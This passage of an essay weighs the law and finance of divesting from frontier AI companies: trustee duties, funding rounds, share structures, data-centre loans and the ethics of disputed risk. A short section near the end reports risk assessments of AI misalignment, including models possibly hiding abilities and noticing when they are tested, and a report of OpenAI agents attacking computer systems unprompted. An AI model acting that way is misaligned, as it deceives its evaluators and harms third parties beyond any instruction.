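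Much of the cost depends on how broad the exclusion is. Equable's list has more than 50 companies, including Apple, Tesla and several makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and most of them don't train frontier models. Seven companies account for 63% of the holdings. If a rule aimed at frontier developers covered only a fifth of CalPERS's holdings in the listed companies, it would exclude about 2% of the fund, close to the weight of the four sin industries. But it would be hard to leave Alphabet, one of the seven, out of such a rule. Norway suspended its exclusion rules because it feared losing companies of that size.

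## What the law allows trustees to do

People who think AI companies are dangerous can sell their own shares in them, whatever the cost. Trustees have less freedom because they manage money for other people or for a purpose, and the law requires them to serve those people or that purpose. This fiduciary duty covers their motives as well as their competence, so a trustee who invests skilfully can still break the law by pursuing a private cause.

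A charity's trustees can consider whether a company works against the charity's purpose, such as curing a disease. A pension fund's purpose is to pay pensions, and its members may not share any other aim. A public fund also answers to politicians, who can order it to exclude companies, as Norwegian politicians did, or punish others for excluding them.

### The miners' pensions

The leading English case on pensions is *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The National Union of Mineworkers, led by Arthur Scargill, appointed half the trustees of the miners' pension scheme. Following union policy, these trustees blocked an investment plan because it put more money abroad and into energy companies that competed with coal.

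The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He reasoned that the scheme existed to provide money, so the members' best interests normally meant their best financial interests, as Allen (2022) explains in *Fiduciaries and the power of investment*. Trustees had to put their own opinions aside and even act dishonourably if the members' interests required it, for instance by considering a higher offer after shaking hands on a sale. The union's trustees said that a healthy coal industry would be good for miners, but many beneficiaries had left the industry or were widows, and Megarry thought the benefit to them too remote.

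Megarry allowed an exception where all the beneficiaries were adults with strong moral views, who might prefer a lower return from investments they approved of, though he expected such cases to be very rare. Later judges have softened his approach by asking whether trustees are promoting the proper purpose of the trust, which for a pension scheme is still mainly to pay pensions.

In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, set out a more practical test. Pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think the members share it and if doing so doesn't risk significant financial detriment. Two Supreme Court judges approved this test in 2020, in a case about government guidance against local council pension funds boycotting foreign countries or British arms companies in ways that conflicted with government policy. The court ruled that ministers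 had no power to issue that guidance, but Parliament gave them that power in 2022.

The test leaves "significant" undefined. Allen points out that almost any portfolio carries a risk of significant loss, so trustees can't easily tell how much extra risk would make an ethical policy unlawful.

### The bishop and the Church's money

Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, took the other Church Commissioners to court over apartheid. They already refused to invest in arms, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, but he wanted tighter limits on investing in companies with business in South Africa. In 1991 Sir Donald Nicholls ruled against him.

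Nicholls reasoned that most charities can do more good with more money, so their trustees should normally seek the highest return that is commercially prudent. They could make an exception if an investment conflicted with the charity's aims (as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity), if it would drive away donors or the people the charity helps, or if the charity's founding document allowed ethical criteria. Otherwise, they could accommodate moral objections only if this didn't risk significant financial detriment. They must not use the charity's investments for "making moral statements at the expense of the charity".

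The clergy disagreed about South Africa, so it was hard for the bishop to argue that Christian purposes required his policy. None of the exceptions depends on what the victims of a wrong have asked for, so the appeal from black South Africans, perhaps the campaigners' best moral argument, gave English trustees no separate legal ground for selling.

### Butler-Sloss and the Paris Agreement

Thirty years later, the trustees of two Sainsbury family charities asked the High Court to approve a much broader exclusion. The Ashden Trust had about £42 million and the Mark Leonard Trust about £22 million, and both worked to protect the environment and relieve poverty. The trustees had already sold their fossil fuel shares and now wanted to exclude every company not aligned with the Paris Agreement, potentially half of all listed companies. They admitted they couldn't calculate how much this might cost.

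In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), Mr Justice Michael Green approved the trustees' investment policy. If charity trustees reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes, they may exclude it after weighing how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious any financial loss would be. They can also consider the risk of losing donors or damaging the charity's reputation. If they weigh these factors properly and reach a reasonable policy, they have done their duty, even if a judge would have decided differently.

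The trustees had argued that the law forbade them to hold investments that directly conflicted with their charities' purposes. Green disagreed, which leaves trustees room to keep such investments and try to influence the companies. Somers-Joce and Koch note in *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission* that the two charities had kept single shares in fossil fuel companies so they could press for greener policies at shareholder meetings.

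Green also warned trustees to be careful about decisions made "on purely moral grounds", because a charity's supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree about morality. The warning matters most when the decision could lose money, but it is hard to apply because people often set up charities for moral reasons. Fry (2023), in *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, observes that the Sainsbury trustees may have been acting partly on a moral duty to limit climate change. Their charities could legally support any charitable cause, so the companies they excluded arguably conflicted with the work the trustees had chosen to do rather than with the charities' purposes. Somers-Joce and Koch ask whether a charity that only relieved poverty could adopt the same policy. The judgment doesn't settle this, but such a charity would have a decent case because climate change makes many people poorer.

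### Suing the trustees who won't sell

In *McGaughey v USS*, two academics tried to force Britain's biggest pension fund, the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), to sell its fossil fuel investments. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies belonged to the scheme, which had also cut its members' pensions. They brought a derivative claim, meaning that they sued the directors of the scheme's trustee company, USS Ltd, on the company's behalf.

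McGaughey (2025), one of the claimants, stresses in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims* that they did not call divestment ethical. They argued that fossil fuels had been a bad investment and would become nearly worthless if governments kept their climate promises, so keeping the investments was an improper use of the directors' powers. They also presented a 2019 survey in which a large majority of members wanted to divest.

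The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in July 2023, mostly because the academics had used the wrong procedure. They were beneficiaries of the pension fund but not members of the company. To sue on the company's behalf, they had to show that it had suffered a loss that matched their own and that the directors had gained personally. McGaughey thinks the court ignored good precedents for a more generous rule. The court did not decide whether fossil fuels were too risky to own. The Law Commission's test would have been an obstacle even to a better claim, because it permits trustees to act on members' views but does not require them to.

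### Baltimore and the American endowments

In 1986 Baltimore ordered its pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The funds' trustees challenged the order, and in 1989 Maryland's highest court upheld it in *Board of Trustees v. City of Baltimore*. The court said that trustees need not seek the highest possible return, as long as they earn a reasonable one without undue risk. It considered the cost of divesting too small to breach the trustees' duties. It also rejected the argument that the city was interfering in foreign policy.

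The judges might well have ruled differently if the exclusion had been expensive. The trustees in Baltimore were also following an order from elected politicians, whereas a board that adopts the same policy on its own has to justify the decision itself.

University endowments have more freedom than pension funds. In nearly every state they follow a 2006 model law, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires trustees to invest prudently and consider the institution's charitable purposes. Trustees may also consider an asset's special relationship to those purposes. If Wexcombe runs a medical school, it could use this provision to exclude cigarette makers, but it would have more trouble showing that casinos conflict with teaching. Students can rarely enforce these duties. When Harvard students sued the university over its fossil fuel investments, a Massachusetts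 appeals court ruled in 2016 that they had no standing.

### The federal rules for private pensions

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private workplace pensions in America. Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026) explain its two main duties in *Spence v. American Airlines*. The duty of prudence requires trustees to act with the care and skill of someone familiar with such matters. The duty of loyalty requires them to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of paying benefits and reasonable costs.

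Presidents keep changing how the Labor Department applies these duties to environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Under Donald Trump, the department issued a rule in 2020 that required trustees to consider only financial factors. Under Joe Biden, it replaced this in 2022 with a rule that lets trustees weigh the economic effects of climate change and other ESG factors. If two funds are equally good financially, trustees can choose between them for other reasons. They can also consider what workers want when choosing a menu of financially sound funds.

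The department now wants to abolish both of these freedoms. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the department published the proposal on 23 November and is taking comments for 60 days. The loyalty standard would also apply to shareholder votes. The 2022 rule remains in force for now, but trustees would be unwise to rely on it too heavily, because in April the department told its investigators to prioritise breaches of loyalty and named the pursuit of ESG objectives as an example, according to Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026).

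### Spence v American Airlines

Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines over how the investment manager BlackRock voted the shares in the airline's retirement plans. He argued that BlackRock used the votes to promote social and political causes at the members' expense. BlackRock was also one of the airline's largest shareholders.

In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that American Airlines had been prudent, because it managed the plans as other large employers did, but had been disloyal in letting its ties to BlackRock and its own climate goals influence them. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*, he found that the airline had "utterly failed to loyally investigate" what BlackRock was doing.

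Spence couldn't prove that the members had lost money, so in September 2025 the judge awarded no damages. But the final judgment, *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), permanently bars the airline from allowing votes for non-financial goals that are not in the members' best financial interest. The airline must also add two independent people to the committee that runs the plans. In February 2026 the judge awarded about $4.6 million in legal fees, which may encourage other lawyers to bring such cases.

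This decision came from one trial court and concerned votes rather than exclusion, but it shows that a trustee can lose a case over motives even if they caused no financial loss. The judge accepted that trustees may consider ESG factors that affect an investment's performance. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Law's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* called the line between doing that and pursuing ESG for its own sake "a fuzzy one".

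### Laws against boycotts

Public pension funds are exempt from ERISA but must follow state law, and some states punish financial companies for the kind of exclusion that campaigners want. Texas's SB 13, passed in 2021, requires a state official to list financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and generally forbids state bodies to invest in or contract with those financial companies. SB 19, passed the same year, denies many public contracts to companies that discriminate against the gun industry.

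In February 2026 a federal district court struck down SB 13 for violating free speech and being too vague. The law exempts companies that avoid fossil fuels for an "ordinary business purpose", but according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Antiboycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026), Texas had listed companies that said they had such a purpose. On 29 May an appeals court let Texas enforce the law again while it appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. One of the three judges, James Ho, wrote separately that the law was "about spending, not speech", but Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) reports that neither of the other judges joined his opinion. The ruling did not concern SB 19.

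Oklahoma had a similar energy law, and its public employees' association argued that it hurt pensioners. Companies on the state's blacklist managed more than 60% of the pension system's assets, so dropping them would have been expensive. On 7 April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that the law was unconstitutional when applied to the system, because the state constitution requires the system to act solely in its members' interest. Conservatives usually cite that principle against ethical investing, but a law that makes a pension fund drop managers for boycotting energy companies also spends members' money on a political cause.

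These laws do not protect AI companies. They could still affect an investor who wants to exclude those companies, because a manager who does business with Texas may be wary of offering any product that looks like a boycott.

### One sale, two possible reasons

Suppose Wexcombe's trustees sell their cigarette shares because they expect lawsuits to cost the company more than other investors think. That is an ordinary investment decision. If they sell because cigarettes kill people, they are making an ethical exclusion and need one of the legal grounds for it. Trustees often have both reasons for the same sale. The Sainsbury trustees, for example, thought fossil fuel companies were both overvalued and harmful.

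Trustees should record their real reason for divesting, though in America they have a strong incentive to record only the financial one. If Wexcombe's trustees say that cigarette shares are overpriced, they should be able to produce the analysis. American Airlines lost on the duty of loyalty because of what had influenced it, and emails about saving lives would weaken the case of a committee that claimed to care only about returns.

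Ignoring a financial risk can also get trustees sued. In March 2026 a member of a property company's retirement plan sued the people who ran the plan for choosing a fund that allegedly failed to manage climate risk.

### Two boards and frontier AI

Suppose two English investors, a medical charity and a teachers' pension fund, want to exclude every company that trains frontier AI models from their investments. The charity has £50 million and pays for research into infectious diseases. The fund pays pensions to teachers at private schools.

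The charity would have to show that its trustees reasonably believe these companies may conflict with its purpose. They could argue that a powerful model might help someone make a dangerous virus. *Butler-Sloss* supports them, because it allows trustees to act on a potential conflict and to weigh both its likelihood and its seriousness. But a cancer charity that sells tobacco shares can point to decades of agreed science, whereas informed people disagree about whether AI will cause a pandemic. The same models might also help this charity's researchers find a vaccine. The trustees would need evidence about both possibilities, professional advice on the cost and a written record of how they weighed them.

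Trustees of a charity that fights infectious disease should avoid resting their case against AI investments on the risk of human extinction. Extinction would certainly frustrate the charity's work, but it would frustrate every other charity's work too, so the argument looks more like a general moral objection to AI than a conflict with this charity's purpose.

Donors' views might be a simpler ground for selling AI investments. Suppose the extra risk from excluding AI is equivalent to losing about 0.12 percentage points of return a year, or roughly £60,000. If donors who give £100,000 a year would leave unless the charity sold, the trustees could reasonably sell without deciding whether those donors are right about AI. They would also have to consider whether selling would make other donors leave.

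The pension fund can't appeal to a charitable purpose. To exclude AI companies on moral grounds, its trustees would need good reason to think that the teachers share their concern, and advice that the exclusion doesn't risk significant financial detriment. If a survey found that 45% of members wanted to exclude these companies, 30% wanted to keep them and 25% didn't know, the trustees could hardly say that the teachers shared their concern. Teachers who hold the same values but disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether it is wrong to own the companies, which weakens the moral ground for exclusion.

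The same disagreement weakens a financial case much less. Investors always disagree about what shares are worth, and trustees may act on a reasonable forecast that others reject. The fund could argue that frontier AI companies are overpriced, that regulators may restrict them, or that it has too much money invested in one technology. It would need competent advice but not the members' agreement.

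But the financial case has to match the exclusion. If the trustees fear an AI crash but sell only the companies that train frontier models and keep the chipmakers that supply them, someone may reasonably doubt that a crash was their real concern. The catastrophe that worries campaigners most is a poor financial reason to sell, because if AI killed most of the teachers, it would not matter which shares the fund had owned. The trustees could reply that selling makes the catastrophe less likely, but they would have to show that their own sale had a less remote effect on the members' interests than the one the miners' trustees claimed for coal.

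Trustees of an American fund under ERISA would have even less room to act on moral grounds. For now, they can offer an AI-free fund if it is as good financially as the alternatives, and they can take workers' wishes into account. If the Labor Department adopts its proposal, they will have to justify the choice on risk and return alone.

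## How much financiers can influence frontier AI companies

A medical charity with £50 million is too small to affect frontier AI companies by refusing to own their shares. Larger investors might have more influence, because these companies are spending enormous sums and most of them can't fund this from their own income. The money comes from the earnings of the big technology companies, private sales of shares, the stock market and borrowing for data centres. Withholding money hurts a company only if it needs the money and can't easily get it from someone else. A financier who wants to change the company, rather than just deny it money, must also be able to attach conditions to the funding.

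### Paying from earnings

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft need outside money least. All four train their own models, and all but Meta also rent computing power to other AI companies. Whether they can pay for this themselves depends on their free cash flow, the money left over from ordinary business after they have paid for buildings and equipment. The table gives figures in billions of dollars for the third quarter of 2026, taken from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and a Chinese report on the companies' results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

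| Company | Capital spending in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |

Three of the four spent more than their businesses brought in. They were still profitable, and Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever. A company can report a profit while running short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so $6 billion of servers lowers its profit by about $1 billion a year, but it has to pay the supplier long before then.

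A complete refusal by investors to fund these companies would slow them down but wouldn't stop them. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, $42.4 billion less than its capital spending of roughly $211 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Without borrowing, Amazon could still have paid for about 80% of that spending, and Meta could have paid for about 94% of its spending in the third quarter.

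The rating agency S&P expects six big spenders, including these four and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, 王 reports. Lenders will therefore have more influence over them than a few years ago, though not much, because companies with earnings like these are among the safest borrowers.

### OpenAI's difficult autumn

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or online shop to pay for their models, so they have relied on selling new shares. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) put the company's value that month at $852 billion.

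In its next round, OpenAI first asked for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it was asking for about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had secured about $11 billion by then (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). It then extended the round (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*) and had still not completed it on 1 December.

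Nobody seems to have held back for ethical reasons, but the episode shows that investors can deprive a frontier AI company of money if enough of them hesitate at once. The missing $10 billion matters more than the lower valuation, which does little harm by itself. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to sell 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, instead of about 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The existing owners would rather not give up the extra fifth of a percentage point, but it is hardly a reason to cancel a model.

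At least some of the investors who held back could be replaced. Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, would probably be the largest backers, and that OpenAI would let wealthy individuals buy in later. The deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the Emirates. So investors and companies negotiate over more than price in these rounds, and a big investor in a slow round is well placed to ask for concessions. A university that refuses to invest on principle leaves that opportunity to investors who may care less about safety.

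OpenAI has also delayed its stock market listing. It filed for one in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026. He said there was a lot to do on safety and alignment, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the listing has moved to the first half of 2027. Until then, OpenAI must keep raising money from a fairly small group of private investors, who have more bargaining power over it than public shareholders will have after it lists.

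### Anthropic's money and votes

Anthropic had no such trouble raising money. It raised $65 billion privately in May 2026. In its public offering that November, buyers paid $93.5 billion, including for extra shares that the banks managing the sale used their option to buy. Of that total, $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering.

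Anthropic expects to raise about $117 billion from its public offering, after fees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September, so the offering can cover all of it and leave $46 billion, before counting any revenue. Investors who refuse to buy shares in early 2027 will therefore be withholding money that Anthropic has little need for. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, and the offering covers only about 13% of that. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic will have to ask investors for more.

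The people who bought Anthropic's shares got very little say in the company. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. All the ordinary Class A shares together have the other 49.9%, so the founders could defeat a resolution asking for slower development even if every Class A share backed it.

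Shareholders can't replace the board either. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, elects the other four, and the trustees appoint their own successors.

Shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. This may reassure an investor who worries about safety, because it stops hedge funds from voting through less caution as well as churches from voting through more. But it also removes the usual argument for keeping shares, which is that shareholders can change a company by voting. Yale, whose rules put voting before selling, would know in advance that its votes couldn't overrule the founders. It could still talk to the managers, who might listen but wouldn't have to.

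OpenAI's investors have a similar problem. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the company's directors.

### Suppliers who also invest

Chip makers and cloud companies have set much tighter terms for their funding. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, with each payment due when Anthropic reached a milestone in receiving and deploying AMD's chips. AMD paid the first $2.5 billion in November without waiting for the milestones. Google had offered another $20 billion subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that offer remained after it bought shares in November. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares.

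These contracts show that financiers can make a frontier AI company's money conditional on what it does. A milestone could also be a safety test, with AMD releasing its next $500 million only after outside evaluators had examined the newest model. AMD has little reason to ask for this, though, because delaying the model might also delay AMD's own sales. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

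Suppliers are also harder to replace than other investors because of the equipment they provide. Anthropic could find another buyer for Broadcom's $1 billion of shares in a day, but finding another source of the equipment might take years. But suppliers have less formal power than their holdings suggest. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares, but both hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters.

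A university that wants safety terms might therefore get further as a shareholder in AMD than in Anthropic. AMD's shareholders, whom no founder can outvote, could ask its managers why their contracts set milestones for delivering chips but none for testing models. Those managers also have leverage that the university lacks, because Anthropic needs AMD's chips.

### Borrowing for data centres

Banks that refused to lend to coal companies had more effect than investors who sold shares, so loans for data centres look like a promising place for investors to apply pressure. Meta, for example, has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of its projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings once they are ready, from 2028 in one state and 2029 in the other, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors have to supply the remaining $32.8 billion.

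The outside investors would be harder to deter than the coal companies' banks, because Meta will pay the rent on these buildings. If they had refused, Meta could have paid the $32.8 billion itself by diverting about a quarter of one year's capital spending.

Loans at least come with conditions. Lenders routinely require borrowers to keep their debts below some level, and some already charge a company more if it misses an environmental target. Suppose all $32.8 billion were loans, and the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point whenever Meta broke a promise about safety. Breaking the promise would cost Meta $82 million a year, which is about three hours of its revenue. A right to stop paying out a construction loan would be a far more serious threat. But lenders who use it may be left with an unfinished data centre, so they would probably insist on it only for breaches that put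 their money at risk.

### More exposed than a carmaker in South Africa

There is a fairly strong case that investors will have more influence over frontier AI companies than they had in earlier divestment campaigns. The American companies in South Africa did very little of their business there and could fund it from profits, whereas Anthropic raised about $180 billion of new money between May and November 2026 to build its main product. The usual objection to selling existing shares doesn't apply to refusing to buy newly issued ones.

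These companies have also committed years in advance to buying computing that they don't yet have all the money to pay for. South African banks got into somewhat similar trouble in 1985, although their foreign lenders could demand repayment, which shareholders can't do. Still, a company with $900 billion of commitments would be in trouble if investors lost confidence in it for two years.

Demand for AI shares is strong, however. Anthropic's began trading a third above the offer price. They had fallen to $88.91 by the close of the next day, but this was still more than the original buyers had paid. Index funds add to the demand, because anyone who buys in the offering knows that these funds will soon have to buy too.

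Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a rough estimate of a boycott's effect. Suppose AI companies make up a tenth of the stock market, their returns have a correlation of 0.7 with those of other companies, and a fifth of all investors refuse to own them. The boycott would then raise their cost of capital by about 7.7 basis points, ten times the effect on cigarette makers. If investors would otherwise require a 5% return, AI companies would be worth about 1.5% less. Anthropic, which has raised $117 billion, would have raised perhaps $1.8 billion less, about as much as nine days of the payments it owes this year. The loss would be larger for a company whose profits mostly lie in the distant future, but persuading a fifth of the world's investors to join a boycott would be an extraordinary achievement.

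A successful boycott would also hurt some companies much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, whereas Alphabet and Meta could carry on at a slower pace. Cutting off funding to the first two might put Alphabet and Meta ahead, or make Anthropic more dependent on Google and Amazon. That would be a bad result for anyone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of the four. It would matter less to someone who thinks the danger is competition itself, since AI development might well be slower with fewer competitors.

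Refusing to invest therefore has the best chance of working in a private round that is already short of buyers. Wexcombe's $10 million would be only 0.05% of OpenAI's $20 billion, but 60 institutions that each withheld $100 million would remove $6 billion, more than half of what OpenAI had secured by early November. But this would work only if OpenAI had been counting on their money, and most universities and pension funds were never going to invest that much directly.

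### What investors and campaigners have done

Some large investors have started to discuss what they could do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and conducted 60 interviews. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) reports that the investors discussed which aims and actions they could pursue and what would help them. The organisers thought that people who work on AI governance had paid investors little attention.

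Most of those who attended came from stewardship teams, which vote shares and talk to companies, and they dealt mainly with publicly traded shares. They are the right people to question Alphabet or Microsoft. But Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded until November, and OpenAI's still are not. These investors therefore had little access to the two companies that most needed money while those companies were raising it privately.

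Shareholders have proposed resolutions about AI at several big technology companies, mostly asking for reports on its risks. Even a heavily defeated resolution can be useful, as Campaign GM found at General Motors. At Meta and Anthropic, where founders control the vote, the only uncertainty is how large the minority will be.

Funds that call themselves responsible have mostly invested in technology companies rather than avoided them. They bought the shares for years because they earned good returns and the companies seemed to pollute little, and Ellmen describes their managers' discomfort now that the public has turned against the industry. Some investors want funds without AI, but a fund that still owns Microsoft and Alphabet doesn't offer that, whatever its label. The three foundations that bought Anthropic shares wanted to influence the company rather than keep away from it.

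The consumer boycott QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT, which could affect OpenAI's financing as well as its sales. If a million subscribers who pay $20 a month cancelled, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, a small amount compared with the sums it raises. But investors are paying for future revenue, and if they value the company at 25 times its yearly sales, those cancellations would reduce its value by $6 billion. A boycott just before the listing in 2027 would be especially awkward for OpenAI. The boycott would have to persuade paying customers, since OpenAI loses much less when someone gives up a free account.

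No organised campaign to divest from frontier AI companies has yet become prominent. Kemp and colleagues knew of none in 2024, and the anger that Ellmen describes two years later was mostly about data centres. Hundreds of American communities have campaigned against new ones. More than 500 municipalities have blocked or restricted them, and New York State has imposed a one-year pause. In a poll for the news site Heatmap, support for a data centre in the respondent's own community fell from 43% in August 2025 to 15% a year later.

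These campaigners have a kind of power that investors lack. If Wexcombe refuses to buy OpenAI's shares, a fund in Abu Dhabi can buy them instead, but nobody else can approve a data centre in a town that has refused it. The company can look for another town, though it may have to start again with the land, the power lines and the neighbours.

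## Which arguments hold when the harm is prospective and disputed

The campaigns against apartheid and tobacco could take the harm for granted. Investors who refuse to fund frontier AI companies are mostly worried about a catastrophe that has never happened and that many informed people don't expect, so each of the earlier campaigns' arguments needs an extra premise about risk when applied to AI. The harms are easier to predict for a town that turns away a data centre to avoid noise and higher electricity bills.

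### How much informed people disagree

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The survey is now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since.

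Some estimates are much higher. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has put the chance at 10% within 20 years and, at another time, at more than 50%. Estimates this far apart show that he is seriously worried, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability.

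AI companies also assess the danger themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" six months earlier, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company admitted that it might be underestimating its models' hidden abilities and how often they noticed that they were being tested.

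METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

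A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had much better access this time, but readers could not see most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping rival developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

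The leaders of these companies have started asking for a slower pace. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that critics accuse Anthropic of hype when it gives such warnings.

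A trustee can reasonably believe that the risk is serious or that it is small, but would find it much harder to defend the belief that there is nothing to worry about.

### Whether a risk is already an injury

Suppose a man enters his neighbour's bedroom while she sleeps, points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. She is no worse off, yet almost everyone would say that he has wronged her.

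The man seems to have wronged her because he had no justification for risking her life. Another explanation is that the risk was itself a harm, since she would have paid a great deal to avoid it. That is less plausible, because it implies that a company commits a social injury just by running a delivery van, which puts pedestrians at some risk. On the first view, a company can wrong people before anything happens to them, but only if the risk is unjustified. Whether it is depends on how large the risk is, who gains from it, and what the company does to reduce it.

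Yale's rules partly allow for this. Their definition of social injury includes breaking rules that protect health and safety, and a factory can break fire regulations for years without having a fire. Few such rules exist yet for frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of development. If Congress passed it, a company that skipped a required test would commit a social injury under Yale's definition even if its model turned out to be harmless. Without such a law, Yale's committee would need criteria on which academics broadly agree, and the AI researchers' survey shows little agreement.

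Harvard's decision on tobacco was also about risk. Its president, Derek Bok, objected to products that create "a substantial and unjustified risk of harm to other human beings" (World Economic Forum, 2015). But with millions of smokers, it was certain that many would die, and researchers could count the deaths. With an extinction risk, either everybody dies or nobody does, so researchers cannot confirm an estimate of the risk by counting early deaths.

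The Kew Gardens principle supports a more modest duty than selling, and one that needs much weaker evidence. A neighbour who hears an ambiguous cry may not have to call the police, but she ought at least to look out of the window. Likewise, an investor that isn't sure whether an AI company is endangering people could ask the company to let outside evaluators in, and could vote for shareholder resolutions to the same effect.

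### Sharing in a wrong before any damage

The taint argument depends on whether imposing an unjustified risk is wrong even if no harm follows, as in the revolver case. If it is, the board is already doing wrong on behalf of every shareholder, and investors share in that wrong before any catastrophe occurs. If only the catastrophe would be wrong, owning the shares is innocent until it happens, and if it were human extinction, no shareholders would survive to bear the blame.

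The first answer is better, but it makes taint depend on the company's conduct. Langtry's argument was about boards that tolerate wrongdoing for years. It applies more strongly to a company that hides test results than to one that publishes them and delays a model because of them, even if their models are equally dangerous.

A company can also profit from a risk that never leads to harm. Suppose a mining company saves $1 million a year by not ventilating a mine, and the mine never explodes. The company still made that money by endangering its miners. Similarly, an AI company might skip safety tests, release a model three months early and earn an extra $2 billion. If Wexcombe owned one share in every 10,000, its part of that gain would be $200,000. The rest of its income from the company would come from customers who found the model useful.

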